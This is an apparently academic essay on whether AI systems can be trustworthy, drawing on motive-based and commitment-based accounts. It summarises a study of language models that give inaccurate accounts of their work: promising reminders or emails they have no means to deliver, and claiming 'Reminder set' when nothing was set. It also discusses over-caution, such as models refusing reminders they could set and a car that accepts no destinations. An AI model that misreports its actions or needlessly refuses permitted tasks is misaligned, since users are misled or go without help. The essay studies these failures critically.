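Karen Jones set out a third alternative to goodwill in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft paper, and published the account in 2012. Jones begins by asking why people need a concept of trustworthiness when they already have the concept of reliability. People can protect themselves from a river by building embankments, but another person, unlike a river, can take their plans into account. If I know that your plans will fail unless I turn up, I can treat that as a reason to turn up, and you can plan on my doing so. Jones thinks we have the concept of trustworthiness to pick out and encourage this way of responding.

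On the resulting definition, B is trustworthy with respect to A in some domain if B is competent in that domain and would treat the fact that A is counting on B as a compelling reason to act. A compelling reason is one that other considerations don't easily outweigh, though an emergency might. B may respond this way out of friendship, professional conscientiousness or ordinary sympathy. Jones therefore doesn't have to tie trustworthiness to a single noble motive, and can allow that strangers are often trustworthy.

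Fear and self-interest still don't qualify, and Jones explains why. Suppose an employee finishes reports on time because the manager punishes lateness. If the employee learns that nobody will punish a late report this week and immediately stops caring whether the manager needs it, then the employee was motivated by the prospect of punishment and treated the manager's need only as a sign that punishment was likely. The same reasoning applies to Trifonov.

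Jones calls this disposition basic trustworthiness, and notes that it is of little use if nobody can tell who has it. People with *rich* trustworthiness can also correctly signal what others can count on them for. To do this, they must know the limits of their own competence, so that they don't promise skills they lack or hide skills they have. They must also understand what others will take as a signal. Friends and certification boards can help with both.

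Jones denies that trustworthiness is a virtue, because being trustworthy to one party can require being untrustworthy to another. To be trustworthy to the resistance, for example, a spy inside a genocidal army may have to let down officers who are counting on the spy. Honesty, by contrast, can't require anyone to lie, although justice might.

### What motives imply about the lists

Baier, Hardin, Potter and Jones weren't trying to explain lists of properties for AI, but their accounts suggest reasons for including some familiar items.

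| Source of reliability | Why competence? | Why honesty? | Why fairness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill (Baier) | A well-meaning person without skill can ruin what you leave in their care | People with discretion could otherwise hide how they used it | Goodwill towards you gives you a reason to expect fair treatment, but not others |
| Encapsulated interest (Hardin) | Bad work could end a relationship that the other party values | So could a lie, if you are likely to discover it | Unfairness matters if it could drive away people whose business the other party wants |
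| Virtue (Potter) | Looking after something properly often takes skill | Honesty is part of good character | So is justice |
| Responsiveness (Jones) | It is part of the definition | Rich trustworthiness requires accurate signals | It matters where someone is counting on fair treatment |

All four accounts support competence and honesty, but their support for fairness depends heavily on who is doing the trusting. Suppose an employer uses a program to rank job applicants. A person with goodwill towards the employer might rank them however the employer liked, even unfairly. Hardin's account gives little protection to an applicant whom the employer will reject and never deal with again. Potter's account best fits the EU's list on fairness, since a just person would treat the applicants fairly whether or not anyone was relying on it.

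Potter's account has more trouble with competence. As Jones points out, most of us aren't competent to do most things, and this isn't a defect of character. Someone who can't perform surgery is untrustworthy to perform it, but that doesn't make them a worse person.

### The argument that AI cannot be trustworthy

All these explanations assume that the trusted party has motives, interests or a character. The ranking program doesn't seem to have any of these, and several philosophers have concluded that it can't be trustworthy.

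In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) directs this argument at the EU's expert group, which held that the technology itself should be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. Ryan divides accounts of trust into three types. On a rational account, to trust someone is to predict that they will do what you want, whatever their motive. An affective account, like Baier's, adds that they act out of goodwill. A normative account adds that they are committed to the relationship and that others can hold them responsible for breaking that commitment.

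Ryan accepts that people can be confident in an AI system, believe that it is competent and make themselves vulnerable to it, which is all that the rational account requires. But an AI system has no feelings, so it can't be moved by someone counting on it. A programmer could only make it imitate signs of concern. It also can't bear responsibility for harm, which Ryan thinks belongs to the people who develop and use it. AI therefore doesn't meet the requirements of the affective and normative accounts. Ryan thinks the rational account describes reliance rather than trust. It implies that the sexist employer's staff can trust him as long as his record is good.

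Ryan also discusses an example from Tavani, who imagines a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital, but the robot won't drive through a red light. Tavani feels let down, but says it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its software left it no freedom to do anything else. Ryan thinks disappointment is the right response to the robot, as it is to a lift that breaks down.

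Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what trust is for. Drawing on Jones and Thomas Simpson, Al argues that trust and trustworthiness help people deal with their vulnerability to others, but only if the trusted party can respond to trust. Al uses this requirement to answer the objection that we already trust some things that aren't human. Animals and institutions may be able to respond to trust, Al says, but narrow AI systems (those built for limited tasks) can't. Al recommends that we direct our trust to those who can respond to it and be held responsible.

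I think the strongest part of this case is the comparison with Kant's neighbours.

Like Kant, a program that ranks applicants well is regular for reasons that have nothing to do with the people who depend on it. Calling a system trustworthy needn't excuse the company that made it, since parents can trust a babysitter and still hold the agency responsible if something goes wrong. The worry about responsibility is therefore a less convincing argument about what trustworthiness is.

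Ryan and Al also limit their arguments to narrow AI, but many current systems can do a wide range of tasks. Greater range makes Jones's condition harder to dismiss, even though it doesn't give a system feelings. A language model can write that a user is counting on it and then act accordingly, but we need evidence about its dispositions to tell whether what it wrote explains how it acted. Jones also wrote in 1996 that we can trust only agents, "natural or artificial", and counted firms and government bodies as having wills in a generous sense.

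### Do we need to know about motives?

Simon Blackburn remarked in 1998 that we often trust people while knowing little about their psychology, and assume only that it is "sufficient to get the job done". Passengers who trust a pilot, for example, rarely know whether the pilot is motivated by concern for them, professional pride or the salary. If Blackburn is right, a machine's lack of a psychology seems an odd reason to deny that it is trustworthy.

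This shows that people can trust without knowing the other party's motives, but not that the motives are irrelevant. People also buy gold rings without knowing much chemistry, but a ring's chemical composition still determines whether it is gold. Passengers might well stop trusting the pilot if they learned that only a threat was keeping the pilot from crashing the plane. Jones adds that if any motive sufficient for the job will do, trustworthy people have nothing in common except a tendency to do the job. Calling someone trustworthy would then not explain why they do it or how to encourage it.

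Kelp and Simion's account can accommodate the sexist employer without making motives part of all trustworthiness. They treat trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they would say that the employer is trustworthy about treating his employees well, but not about doing so for the right reason. Motives then matter only where someone is obliged to have particular motives. This seems a fair description of the employer, and it leaves open whether a machine could meet the obligations that don't concern motives.

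### Can a machine betray anyone?

Fei Song, who defends a goodwill account, objects that Kelp and Simion's view has an implausible consequence. If trust differs from reliance because only trust can be betrayed, and if AI systems can be trustworthy, then it seems AI systems can betray us. Song thinks current AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy, and would place trust in the wider networks that include people with goodwill.

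Kelp and Simion reply that the argument depends on the false assumption that if something is trustworthy, people may trust it. Their counterexample is the prankster's victim, a trustworthy person whom nobody ought to trust. But this doesn't help much, because the victim could still betray someone who trusted them. The example therefore doesn't show how something incapable of betrayal could be trustworthy.

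Kelp and Simion's more important reply is that machines may be able to betray us. Unlike John, who had no duty to bring sandwiches, an AI system has functions, and they think it therefore ought to do certain things. A diagnostic system ought to find tumours, so a patient can have a normative expectation of it, and they think this is enough to make betrayal possible.

It is doubtful that every "ought" works this way. A heart ought to pump blood, and people do sometimes say that their bodies have betrayed them, but nobody thinks a failing heart has wronged them. John's colleagues would have felt betrayed only if he had *owed* them lunch. Kelp and Simion have to show that a system's functions give it something like an obligation to its users, or give up the idea that trust always involves the possibility of betrayal. They have an argument for giving it up. People say that they trust in God,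 and many of them believe that God's nature rules out betrayal. Someone like Baier could accept this argument and still deny that machines can be trusted, since these believers are relying on God's goodwill.

Kelp and Simion also appeal to the way people ordinarily talk. Someone may say they trust their own car, which is nearly new and well maintained, and distrust a neighbour's, which is falling apart and hasn't passed a safety test in years. If nobody can trust a car, ordinary speakers are mistaken, and anyone who holds that view needs an error theory, which would explain why so many people make this mistake.

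They may not need one, because "trust" could have two senses. The encyclopedia describes Paul Faulkner's distinction between predictive trust, which is reliance together with a belief that things will go well, and affective trust, which includes the expectation that the other party will come through *because* they ought to. Only affective trust can end in betrayal. On this view, the car's owner is right to say "I trust my car", but "trust" means something different there than in "I trust my doctor". The drawback is that a company could then truthfully advertise "trustworthy AI" and mean only that the AI is reliable.

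Finally, Kelp and Simion argue that we need an account on which diagnostic systems can be trustworthy now, and not only if they one day acquire goodwill, because patients may be worse off if they distrust an accurate system. But the benefits of trusting a system aren't evidence that it is trustworthy. If patients only need to know that the system is accurate, it would be simpler to tell them that.

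### Removing responsiveness from the definition

Another way to make room for machines is to change Jones's definition. People can be competent and still refuse to help, so a definition for them has to include something that makes them use their competence. A machine can't decide to withhold its competence, so one could argue that the responsiveness requirement addresses a purely human problem, and that excluding machines for not meeting it assumes what it is supposed to prove.

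Without that requirement, a thing is trustworthy if it is reliably competent. For AI, this means performance (the system is accurate at its task) and robustness (it stays accurate when conditions change). A system can perform well without being robust. ALVINN, an early self-driving vehicle, learned to drive along a dirt road with a ditch on its right, and drove well there. When its developers turned it round, it swerved from side to side, because it had learned to steer partly by the ditch, which was now on its left. Privacy would count as part of competence where the task requires it, as it does for a program that transcribes confidential court hearings.

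The revised definition is clear, and engineers can test whether a system satisfies it. It also lets us compare a human taxi driver and a driverless taxi by the same standard. But the charge of circularity seems unfair to Jones, who had a reason for including responsiveness beyond stopping competent people from refusing to help. Jones argued that responding to dependence distinguishes trustworthiness from reliability, so a definition without responsiveness needs another way to distinguish them.

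Defenders of the revision can point out that trustworthiness requires competence, whereas something can be reliably bad, like a clock that is always an hour slow. They can add that we sometimes trust people with no track record with us because they have a diploma. These differences are real, but they separate trustworthiness only from consistency, not from being reliably good at something. If Kant kept to his timetable in rain, snow and war, he would be accurate and robust, and his neighbours could rely on him even more to tell the time.

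Robustness captures part of what motive accounts get right. The sexist employer behaves well until the law changes, and ALVINN drove well until the ditch moved. In each case, the source of the good results would stop producing them in slightly different circumstances. So it is worth asking why a machine gets the right answer even if it has no motives, because the explanation helps us predict what it will do in untested conditions. But this treats the source of reliability as evidence of further reliability, and Baier and Jones wanted the source to matter for more than that.

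### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Researchers have also used motives to criticise lists of properties for trustworthy AI. In *Wasabi*, Singh and Singh (2022) start from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model of trust, in which people trust someone they believe has ability, benevolence and integrity. Singh and Singh turn this into a model of trustworthiness by asking whether the trusted party really has these qualities. Ability means promoting the truster's goals, benevolence means promoting their interests, and integrity means promoting their values.

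They then assign the properties on lists published by the consultancy Deloitte and the technology company IBM to the three qualities. Robustness, for example, mostly concerns ability, while explainability has more to do with benevolence, because an explanation may help someone get a better outcome next time. They conclude that the lists mostly cover ability and don't sufficiently cover people's interests and values. A system could therefore have every property on a list and still not serve the interests of the people who depend on it. They present the assignments as their own intuitions, so their conclusion depends on whether those intuitions are right.

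Singh and Singh support the model with court cases because, they argue, judges and juries examine disputes about trustworthiness unusually carefully. In the case of the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank ruptured in a rear-end collision, they treat the faulty design as a failure of ability and Ford's silence about the danger as a failure of integrity. They link the faulty design to the compensatory damages and the silence to the punitive damages. In another case, the US Coast Guard tried to lift a woman from the water by helicopter without securing her to the cable, and she fell to her death. The court held that the Coast Guard had taken on a duty of care when it started the rescue. Singh and Singh infer that a trustworthy AI system would recognise duties to people it happens to affect, such as a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car.

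The Pinto case also shows why this scheme doesn't give machines motives. Ford failed to disclose the danger, so the lack of integrity was Ford's, not the car's. Singh and Singh accept something like this, since they treat AI as part of a larger system of people, technology and norms. Their criticism of the lists may then be correct, but the lists mainly omit the conduct of the people around the machine. The three qualities also form a list, though a shorter one, so we can still ask why benevolence belongs on it. The natural answer is Baier's, that someone with discretion but no goodwill could use that discretion against us.

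### Motive accounts and the four tests

That answer helps motive accounts explain why different systems need different properties. If motives and honesty matter because a system has discretion, then honest reporting should matter more for a software agent that can spend its user's money than for a thermostat, which has almost nothing to decide. It should also matter more where users can't easily check what happened. These predictions seem right, but they don't depend on the agent having motives, because a misleading report would hide bad decisions whatever caused them.

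Motive accounts do less well at selecting the items on the EU's list. They give good reasons to include competence and honesty, and Potter can add fairness and perhaps environmental well-being, since a person of good character would care about future generations. But these reasons apply to people and companies. For a program that reads X-rays, they explain at most why its developer should be competent, honest and fair.

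Potter's definition risks being circular, and Baier's would too if "goodwill" came to mean whatever motives trustworthy people have. Jones avoids circularity by explaining, without mentioning trust, what it is to count on someone. You count on a person when your plans include an expectation about them and you will be worse off if it turns out to be false.

Jones also separates trustworthiness from reliability more clearly than the others do, and the condition that separates them excludes any machine that can't treat a person's dependence as a reason. Ryan and Al would think this is the right result, but Purves and colleagues would consider it a failure because they don't want an account to reserve trustworthiness for full moral agents. If one diagnostic program can be more trustworthy than another, and not just more reliable, something other than goodwill has to explain the difference.

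## An assistant that promises what it cannot do and accounts based on commitments

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to remind them to pay the rent tomorrow, and it replies that it will do so at 9 am. The assistant has no scheduler and runs only when the user sends a message, so no reminder will come. The user can object that the assistant promised something it cannot do, without knowing what its motives are or whether it has any.

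Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, measured how often language models make promises like this. They define a commitment as a debtor owing a creditor some action once a condition holds, within a certain period, unless something releases the debtor. Here the assistant owes the user a reminder once the next morning arrives. The commitment is *empty* if nothing in the assistant's set-up could produce the reminder in time. The set-up includes its tools and whether it can act after replying, schedule actions, remember earlier conversations and pass work to other people.

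When an assistant promises something it cannot do, the commitment fails as soon as the assistant makes it. A developer can therefore detect the failure from the reply and the assistant's set-up, before the promised action is due. This differs from a person who promises to water your plants and then forgets, since that person could have kept the promise.

The promise "I'll remind you tomorrow" is empty if the assistant won't be running then, as is "I'll email you the summary" if it has no email tool, or "A colleague will call you back" if it can't pass the request to anyone. Tang and colleagues also count two related failures, in which an assistant claims that a reminder is already set when it isn't, or has a scheduler and promises a reminder but never uses the scheduler.

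### How often models promise too much

The team put together 293 requests for something to happen later, 153 by filling in templates and the rest by adapting voice-assistant commands and customer-support messages. They gave the requests to four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often the replies failed in any of these ways when the models could see their tools but had no other information about what they could do after replying.

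| Set-up | What the assistant has | Replies that failed |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Nothing | 45.9% |
| Basic tools | A clock, a calculator and a document search | 32.8% |
| Scheduler | Basic tools, plus scheduled tasks and reminders | 14.8% |
| Memory | Basic tools, plus notes that last between conversations | 28.8% |
| Tickets | Basic tools, plus a way to pass cases to human staff | 23.7% |

Without tools, 37.2% of replies contained an empty commitment and another 8.7% claimed an action that never happened. Among the weaker models, failure rates ranged from 35.5% of replies for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, mostly because it told users what it couldn't do.

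GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own, so the comparison may favor it. When Tang and colleagues checked the judge against two human annotators, they found that it sometimes mistook an honest refusal for an empty commitment. After correcting for this, the four smaller models would still have a failure rate of at least 31.5%. Another reason the rates are high is that every request invited a promise. In chat logs from 2023 and 2024, where users seldom asked for anything to be done later, the team detected 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000 replies, and a small human check suggested that the true figure was nearer 0.4.

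The team then tested three ways to reduce the failures. Telling the models in plain sentences that they couldn't act between messages cut the failure rate without tools from 45.9% to 25.0%, but the equivalent description made no difference to models with a scheduler. Instructions to use the right tool or admit the limit cut the rate without tools by 40.6 percentage points, but they also made models with a scheduler refuse more reminders that they could have set (a rise of 8.8 points). Having each model rewrite the replies that the judge flagged cut the failure rate without tools by 42.5 points and raised needless refusals by only 0.8 points in models with a scheduler.

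### Caution and diligence

Katherine Hawley's account explains what is wrong with the assistant's reply without mentioning motives. In *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019), Hawley argues that being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments, which takes caution in making commitments and diligence in keeping them. An assistant that promises a reminder without having a scheduler fails at caution, and one that has a scheduler but doesn't use it fails at diligence.

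People with good intentions can still be untrustworthy. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, a short post for a philosophy blog, describes a terribly nice person who can't say no to a request, takes on too much and misses deadlines. Another nice person overestimates their own skills and disappoints people later. Hawley thought that many of us are untrustworthy in these ways much more often than through deliberate dishonesty.

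Hawley also argued that people can bear us ill will without deserving our distrust. Lewendon-Evans's 2020 review of the book quotes her example of a deeply honourable person who campaigns to have Hawley imprisoned for real and heinous crimes. This person tries to frustrate Hawley's plans, but openly and honestly. The example is effective against the idea that ill will makes distrust appropriate, but less so against Baier, who could agree that the campaigner doesn't deserve distrust and add that Hawley has no reason to *trust* the campaigner either.

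For Hawley, a commitment is not a state of mind. If you accept an invitation to a party and later can't be bothered to go, you are still committed to going. Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, quotes Hawley as saying that commitments can be implicit, trivial or unwelcome, and that roles and circumstances can confer them. This makes the account promising for machines, since a system wouldn't need intentions to have a commitment. But Hawley explained commitment through examples and didn't analyse it in simpler terms, so we can't tell from the account what kinds of thing can have one.

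Hawley thought that trust and distrust are both out of place where there is no commitment. Suppose two armed strangers meet in a lawless desert in the Wild West, where nobody has promised, even implicitly, to respect anyone's life. If one shoots the other, the killer has many vices but isn't untrustworthy.

Tallant accepts most of this but thinks that Hawley's definition of distrust is too broad. Ethel is going on holiday, and Alice and Alistair both promise to water the plants. Ethel chooses Alistair, who has been having a hard time and could use the distraction. Ethel knows that Alice made a commitment but doesn't rely on Alice to keep it. This meets Hawley's definition of distrust, even though Ethel doesn't distrust Alice. Tallant therefore adds that the person must hold back *because* they doubt whether they can rely on the other. Similarly, someone who turns down an assistant's reminder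 because they like their old alarm clock needn't distrust the assistant.

### From commitments to a list of properties

Hawley's account explains why competence and honesty about limits belong on a list of properties that make a system trustworthy. Nobody can keep a commitment to do what they can't do. An assistant that can't set reminders avoids an unfulfilled commitment if it says so and suggests a phone alarm instead.

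Honesty about the past and present follows from Hawley's view that to assert something is partly to promise to speak truthfully. On this view, the speaker keeps or breaks the promise in the act of speaking, so an assistant that replies "Reminder set" when it has set nothing breaks it immediately, whatever happens the next morning.

The case for transparency is more limited. People need to know what someone has committed to before they can plan around it, so a developer has a reason to publish what an assistant can do after a conversation ends. That reason doesn't extend to the assistant's inner workings unless somebody has committed to explaining them. A lender that tells applicants it will explain every rejection has made such a commitment, but the maker of a spam filter probably hasn't.

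Commitments also explain why the same behaviour can be trustworthy in one system and not in another. Two assistants could use the same model and give the same reply about the rent. If only one has a scheduler and has set the reminder, only that one is trustworthy for the task. An assessor who looked only at the model or the wording of its replies would miss the difference.

A model that is cautious without tools isn't always diligent with them. In the experiment, Llama 3.1 8B failed in half of its replies when it had no tools, but with a scheduler it backed 77.1% of its replies with a tool call, far more than any other model. Qwen3.5 9B was the most careful without tools, but with a scheduler it declined 15.0% of the requests it could have fulfilled. A user choosing between the two models for a reminder would therefore need to know whether they had a scheduler.

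### Whose promise is it?

A promise made by a chatbot might belong to the chatbot, to the company that runs it, or to nobody. One relevant case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the reply, Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply also linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied on time. Air Canada refused a refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

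Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. The airline had to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages.

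Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, not for breaking a promise. The airline owed its customer reasonable care to keep its information accurate and had failed to take it. The damages still came to the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost, so Moffatt ended up roughly where the promised refund would have left them. The decision is good evidence that a company can't disown its chatbot's replies. It doesn't settle whether the chatbot had a commitment of its own, because Rivers didn't need to decide that.

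Hawley's account fits most naturally with the view that the commitment belongs to the company. A company makes some commitments through what its receptionist tells callers, and it seems to do the same through a chatbot in that role. When Tang and colleagues had the models act as a utility company's support agent with no tools, 27.3% of the commitments in their replies were promises that a colleague or team would act, compared with 1.3% for a general assistant. Tang and colleagues class these promises as empty because one agent can't directly commit another. But a company can commit its own staff, so a customer could fairly hold the company to the promise even if no employee ever hears of it. Giving the models a ticket tool eliminated this type of failure.

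Hawley might not have welcomed this extension. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, reports that Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups, mainly because the distinction between trust and reliance doesn't seem to apply to them. Bennett argues that an account based on commitments can still cover groups. Even if Bennett is right, some assistants are not run by a company. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own laptop can get the same reply about the rent, and it is hard to name anyone else who owes them a reminder. Unless the model itself can have commitments, the reply misleads the user without breaking a commitment to them.

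### Contracts and trustworthiness profiles

Engineers have developed a version of this idea that doesn't depend on who made the promise. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) borrow from Hawley and Tallant and argue that people always trust an AI system to uphold some *contract*, a stated expectation about its behaviour. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can maintain that contract. For example, the contract could be that the system answers correctly, or that it doesn't discriminate by race. They suggest using each of the EU's seven requirements to specify contracts. They like the term partly because it implies that the developer has an obligation.

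A user's trust is *warranted*, on their account, if the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, a researcher could measure how much people trust a system, secretly make the system worse, and measure their trust again. If people trust it just as much, perhaps because they like its polished interface, their trust was unwarranted.

Hawley asks for more than the capability to maintain a contract. Some models in the reminder experiment had a working scheduler, so they were capable of keeping their promises, but they didn't always make the tool call. Excluding replies that mainly asked for more details, Tang and colleagues found no call for 7.6% of the commitments that needed one. Jacovi and colleagues could respond that "capable" should include a strong tendency to perform, but that would bring their definition closer to Hawley's diligence.

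In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) calls the set of all a system's contracts its "trustworthiness profile". A profile might require accuracy above 90% and a false positive rate of at most 7.5% in every demographic group. Profiles differ because designers and users need different things from their systems.

Ferrario also treats trustworthiness as a level that changes over time. In a toy example whose only contract is accuracy above 90%, the system's level at time *t* is

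$$\tau(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if accuracy is at least } 0.9 \\ 0.5 & \text{if accuracy is at least } 0.7 \text{ but below } 0.9 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the world changes and accuracy falls from 92% to 85%, the level drops from 1 to 0.5 until the designers retrain the system. This turns a vague commitment into one engineers can monitor.

But the designers usually write the contracts. In Ferrario's example, a system with 65% accuracy scores 0. If the designers rewrote the contract to require only 60%, the same system would score 1 without being any better. A profile can show whether a system meets its contracts, but we still need to know which contracts it *ought* to have.

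### Bad designs and missing commitments

Simion and Kelp make this point against Hawley's account. They grant that an AI system doesn't literally commit to anything, and suggest on Hawley's behalf that its commitments could come from its design plan. A reminder app would then be "committed" to delivering reminders because its designers meant it to work that way.

But design plans can be bad. Their own example is a cancer detector whose design leaves it unable to recognise simple tumours. A reminder app could have the same problem. Suppose its designers forget that clocks change in spring, so every reminder that week arrives an hour late. The app works as its plan specifies, so it breaks no commitment that comes from the plan. On this account, it would be as trustworthy as an app that handles the change correctly, which seems wrong. A plan can also contain a commitment that it shouldn't, such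 as an instruction to crash whenever a user enters a reminder for a Monday. An app that followed this instruction would also keep all its commitments.

Hawley addressed the case of people who fail to make commitments they should have made. A person who takes on a role or enters a relationship can acquire a *meta-commitment*, a commitment to take on further commitments later. A new receptionist hasn't yet promised to pass on any particular message, but one who refuses to take messages at all is letting the employer down, because taking them comes with the job. Perhaps a reminder app similarly has a meta-commitment to deliver reminders at the right time, because it is a reminder app.

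Simion and Kelp answer that this leaves the source of the meta-commitment unexplained. Particular products and particular models of them have design plans, but nobody drew up a plan for reminder apps in general. If a machine's commitments come from design plans, then reminder apps as a kind have no commitments for a particular app to inherit.

This answer works against the design-plan version of the account, but Hawley didn't need that version. A receptionist's obligations to an employer come from custom, law and what each side can reasonably expect, not from a design plan. The same sources could determine what customers may expect of something sold as a reminder app. So the reply carries over well to the company, which chose to sell the app under that description.

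It is less clear that the reply applies to the app, because the app didn't accept a job as the receptionist did. Hawley did allow that circumstances can impose unwelcome commitments, so acceptance may not be necessary. But we would still need a reason to think that selling an app under a certain name commits the app as well as the seller.

### A car that commits to nothing

Simion and Kelp's other objection concerns a self-driving car that won't take on any commitment, even to drive you to City Hall when you tell it to. This car never has an unfulfilled commitment, so on Hawley's account it seems to be perfectly trustworthy. Simion and Kelp think it is less trustworthy than a car that accepts destinations and sometimes fails to reach them.

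Hawley knew that people can avoid breaking commitments by not making them. In the 2015 post, Hawley called this the "clean-hands" vice of over-caution and gave the example of someone who only offers to *try* to meet a deadline. According to the University of St Andrews' announcement of the book, people who take on too few commitments can become bad friends, colleagues, parents or citizens. Hawley could therefore call the car a bad car but not an untrustworthy one.

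Tang and colleagues treat refusals similarly. An assistant that declined every request would have a failure rate of zero, so they always report needless refusals alongside failures, as a separate fault. This supports Hawley's view that over-caution and over-commitment are different problems, but it is still odd to rate the useless car as fully trustworthy.

Roles may help here too. A company that sells the car as a taxi has a meta-commitment to provide one that accepts destinations, and it breaks this commitment every time the car refuses. The objection then applies only to a car that nobody has offered for any purpose. It seems reasonable to treat such a car like the stranger in the desert, as something it makes no sense to trust or distrust. To get this result, Hawley's definition of trustworthiness would need to require having some commitments as well as not failing to fulfil them.

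Kelp and Simion's own account has to handle a related case, a satnav that nobody ever installs. They say it breaches no obligation, because it ought to guide people only when it is working normally in normal conditions. Unlike the car, the satnav would guide people if someone installed it. This suggests that we should ask what a system would do if someone gave it a task, and we can ask that on a commitment account too.

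### Commitments and the four tests

Accounts based on commitments can include almost any item on the EU's list, as long as somebody has made the relevant commitment. Employers are committed to treating applicants fairly, if only because the law makes that part of their role. If a hospital promises to run its X-ray program on wind power but uses coal, that makes the hospital less trustworthy, but not the program.

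We can easily predict how the list will vary between systems by looking at what people have promised and which roles they have taken on. But a company could shorten the list by promising less. Role-based commitments limit this, since a company that sells smoke alarms is committed to their detecting smoke even if it never explicitly promised that.

Hawley's account separates trustworthiness from reliability without appealing to motives, because people can do something reliably without being committed to doing it, as John did with the sandwiches. For machines, though, the separation depends on who holds the commitments. If companies hold them all, one diagnostic program can be more reliable than another, but only its maker can be more trustworthy.

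Explicit promises don't create a circularity, because we can usually tell what someone has promised without knowing whether they are trustworthy. When a commitment comes with a role, custom and law can often settle what the commitment is, but they may not help much when a product is new. We might then look at what the product is for, in which case its function would largely take the role that Hawley gave to commitments.

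## A cancer detector that misses common tumours

Suppose a hospital buys a program that looks for tumours in scans, and the program never flags common ones. The hospital complains, but the maker's engineers find no fault. The designers left out what the program needed to recognise common tumours, so it is working as they planned.

Simion and Kelp used this detector to argue against the idea that a system's commitments come from its design plan. If the detector falls short of what it ought to do, that standard must come from somewhere other than its designers. Simion and Kelp think it comes from what cancer detectors in general are for.

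### Trustworthiness as a disposition to meet obligations

Their account of AI applies a general account that they first developed for people. On this account, being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, whatever the motive and whether or not the obligations are moral.

The account starts from an ideal. Someone is *maximally trustworthy* for a task if their disposition to meet their obligations to do it is as strong as a disposition can be. Simion and Willard-Kyle explain strength in terms of probability: the likelier a disposition is to show itself when something triggers it in suitable conditions, the stronger it is. The trigger here is the obligation. So the strength of Ann's disposition to wash the dishes when she ought to is roughly

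$$s = P(\text{Ann washes the dishes} \mid \text{it is her turn and conditions are suitable})$$

and Ann would be maximally trustworthy if *s* were 1. Only Ann's own turns count. A flatmate who happily washes up on everyone else's evenings but never on their own has a value of 0, however many plates they clean. And someone who never has a turn can't be trustworthy for the task in more than a trivial sense, because nothing ever triggers the disposition.

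Hardly anyone reaches the maximum of 1, so the account measures degrees of trustworthiness by the distance from it. The threshold for counting as trustworthy depends on the context, and is higher for a restaurant's dishwashers than for teenagers doing the dishes at home.

A claim such as "Ann is a trustworthy physician" covers many tasks, so the context determines both which tasks matter (Simion and Kelp call this breadth) and how strong the disposition must be for each (depth). The relevant tasks include what physicians do, such as diagnosing and prescribing, but they also depend on the interests of the people talking. Ann's patients might care whether she listens, and the hospital's managers whether she keeps her records up to date. The same sentence could then be true when the patients say it and false when the managers do.

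This requires a detector to have obligations, even though it never agreed to any, but it doesn't require the detector to have goodwill or a character.

### Hearts, knives and what detectors are for

Simion and Kelp think that an artefact's obligations come from its functions, which can be of two sorts. Its *design function* is what its maker intended it to do. An artefact has this function even if it never fulfils it, and they give the example of the objects in a Museum of Failed Inventions.

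An *etiological function* comes from a history of success. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood benefited our ancestors, and this benefit partly explains why hearts still exist. Hearts also make a noise, but that isn't their function because it doesn't explain why they exist. A knife usually has both sorts of function. Its designer meant it to cut, and people kept making knives because earlier ones were useful for cutting.

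A thing's function sets standards for how it should work as well as what it should achieve. A heart ought to beat at a normal rate because, in normal conditions, that is how hearts reliably pump blood. Similarly, a detector ought to process scans in whatever way reliably finds tumours. An AI system is then trustworthy for a task to the extent that it is disposed to meet the obligations its functions give it.

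The faulty detector meets the obligations that come from its design. But hospitals keep using cancer detectors because they find tumours, including common ones, and the faulty detector is a cancer detector. It therefore fails an obligation that comes from its etiological function. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, thinks detectors suit this account particularly well, because developers train them to be accurate and keep them because they are. Carter's example is a system that uses a bladder tumour's appearance to predict whether it will spread, and does so more reliably than human experts.

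Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological function overrides the design function when the two conflict. They reason that a thing with a function should above all do its job reliably, and that working as its history requires produces this reliability, while working as its designer intended may not. They add that once people discover a more reliable way of doing the job, designers tend to adopt it in later models.

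Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, gives a more general reason not to let makers decide. A maker's goals help to cause an artefact, but it would take something like magic to put them in an inanimate object. Many useful things also began as accidents. Teflon came from a failed attempt to make a refrigerant, and people kept making it because of what it turned out to do.

However, history isn't always the better guide. Some tumours grow so slowly that treating them does more harm than leaving them alone. Suppose all earlier detectors stayed in use because they found every tumour they could, and a careful designer then builds one that ignores these slow-growing tumours. If the etiological function is to find tumours, the new detector breaches an obligation by ignoring some, even though this is better for patients. Simion and Kelp could reply that the function was really to help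 patients, and that finding tumours was only the usual way to do it. That seems right, but the history fits both descriptions, so we need something else to choose between them.

### Two detectors compared

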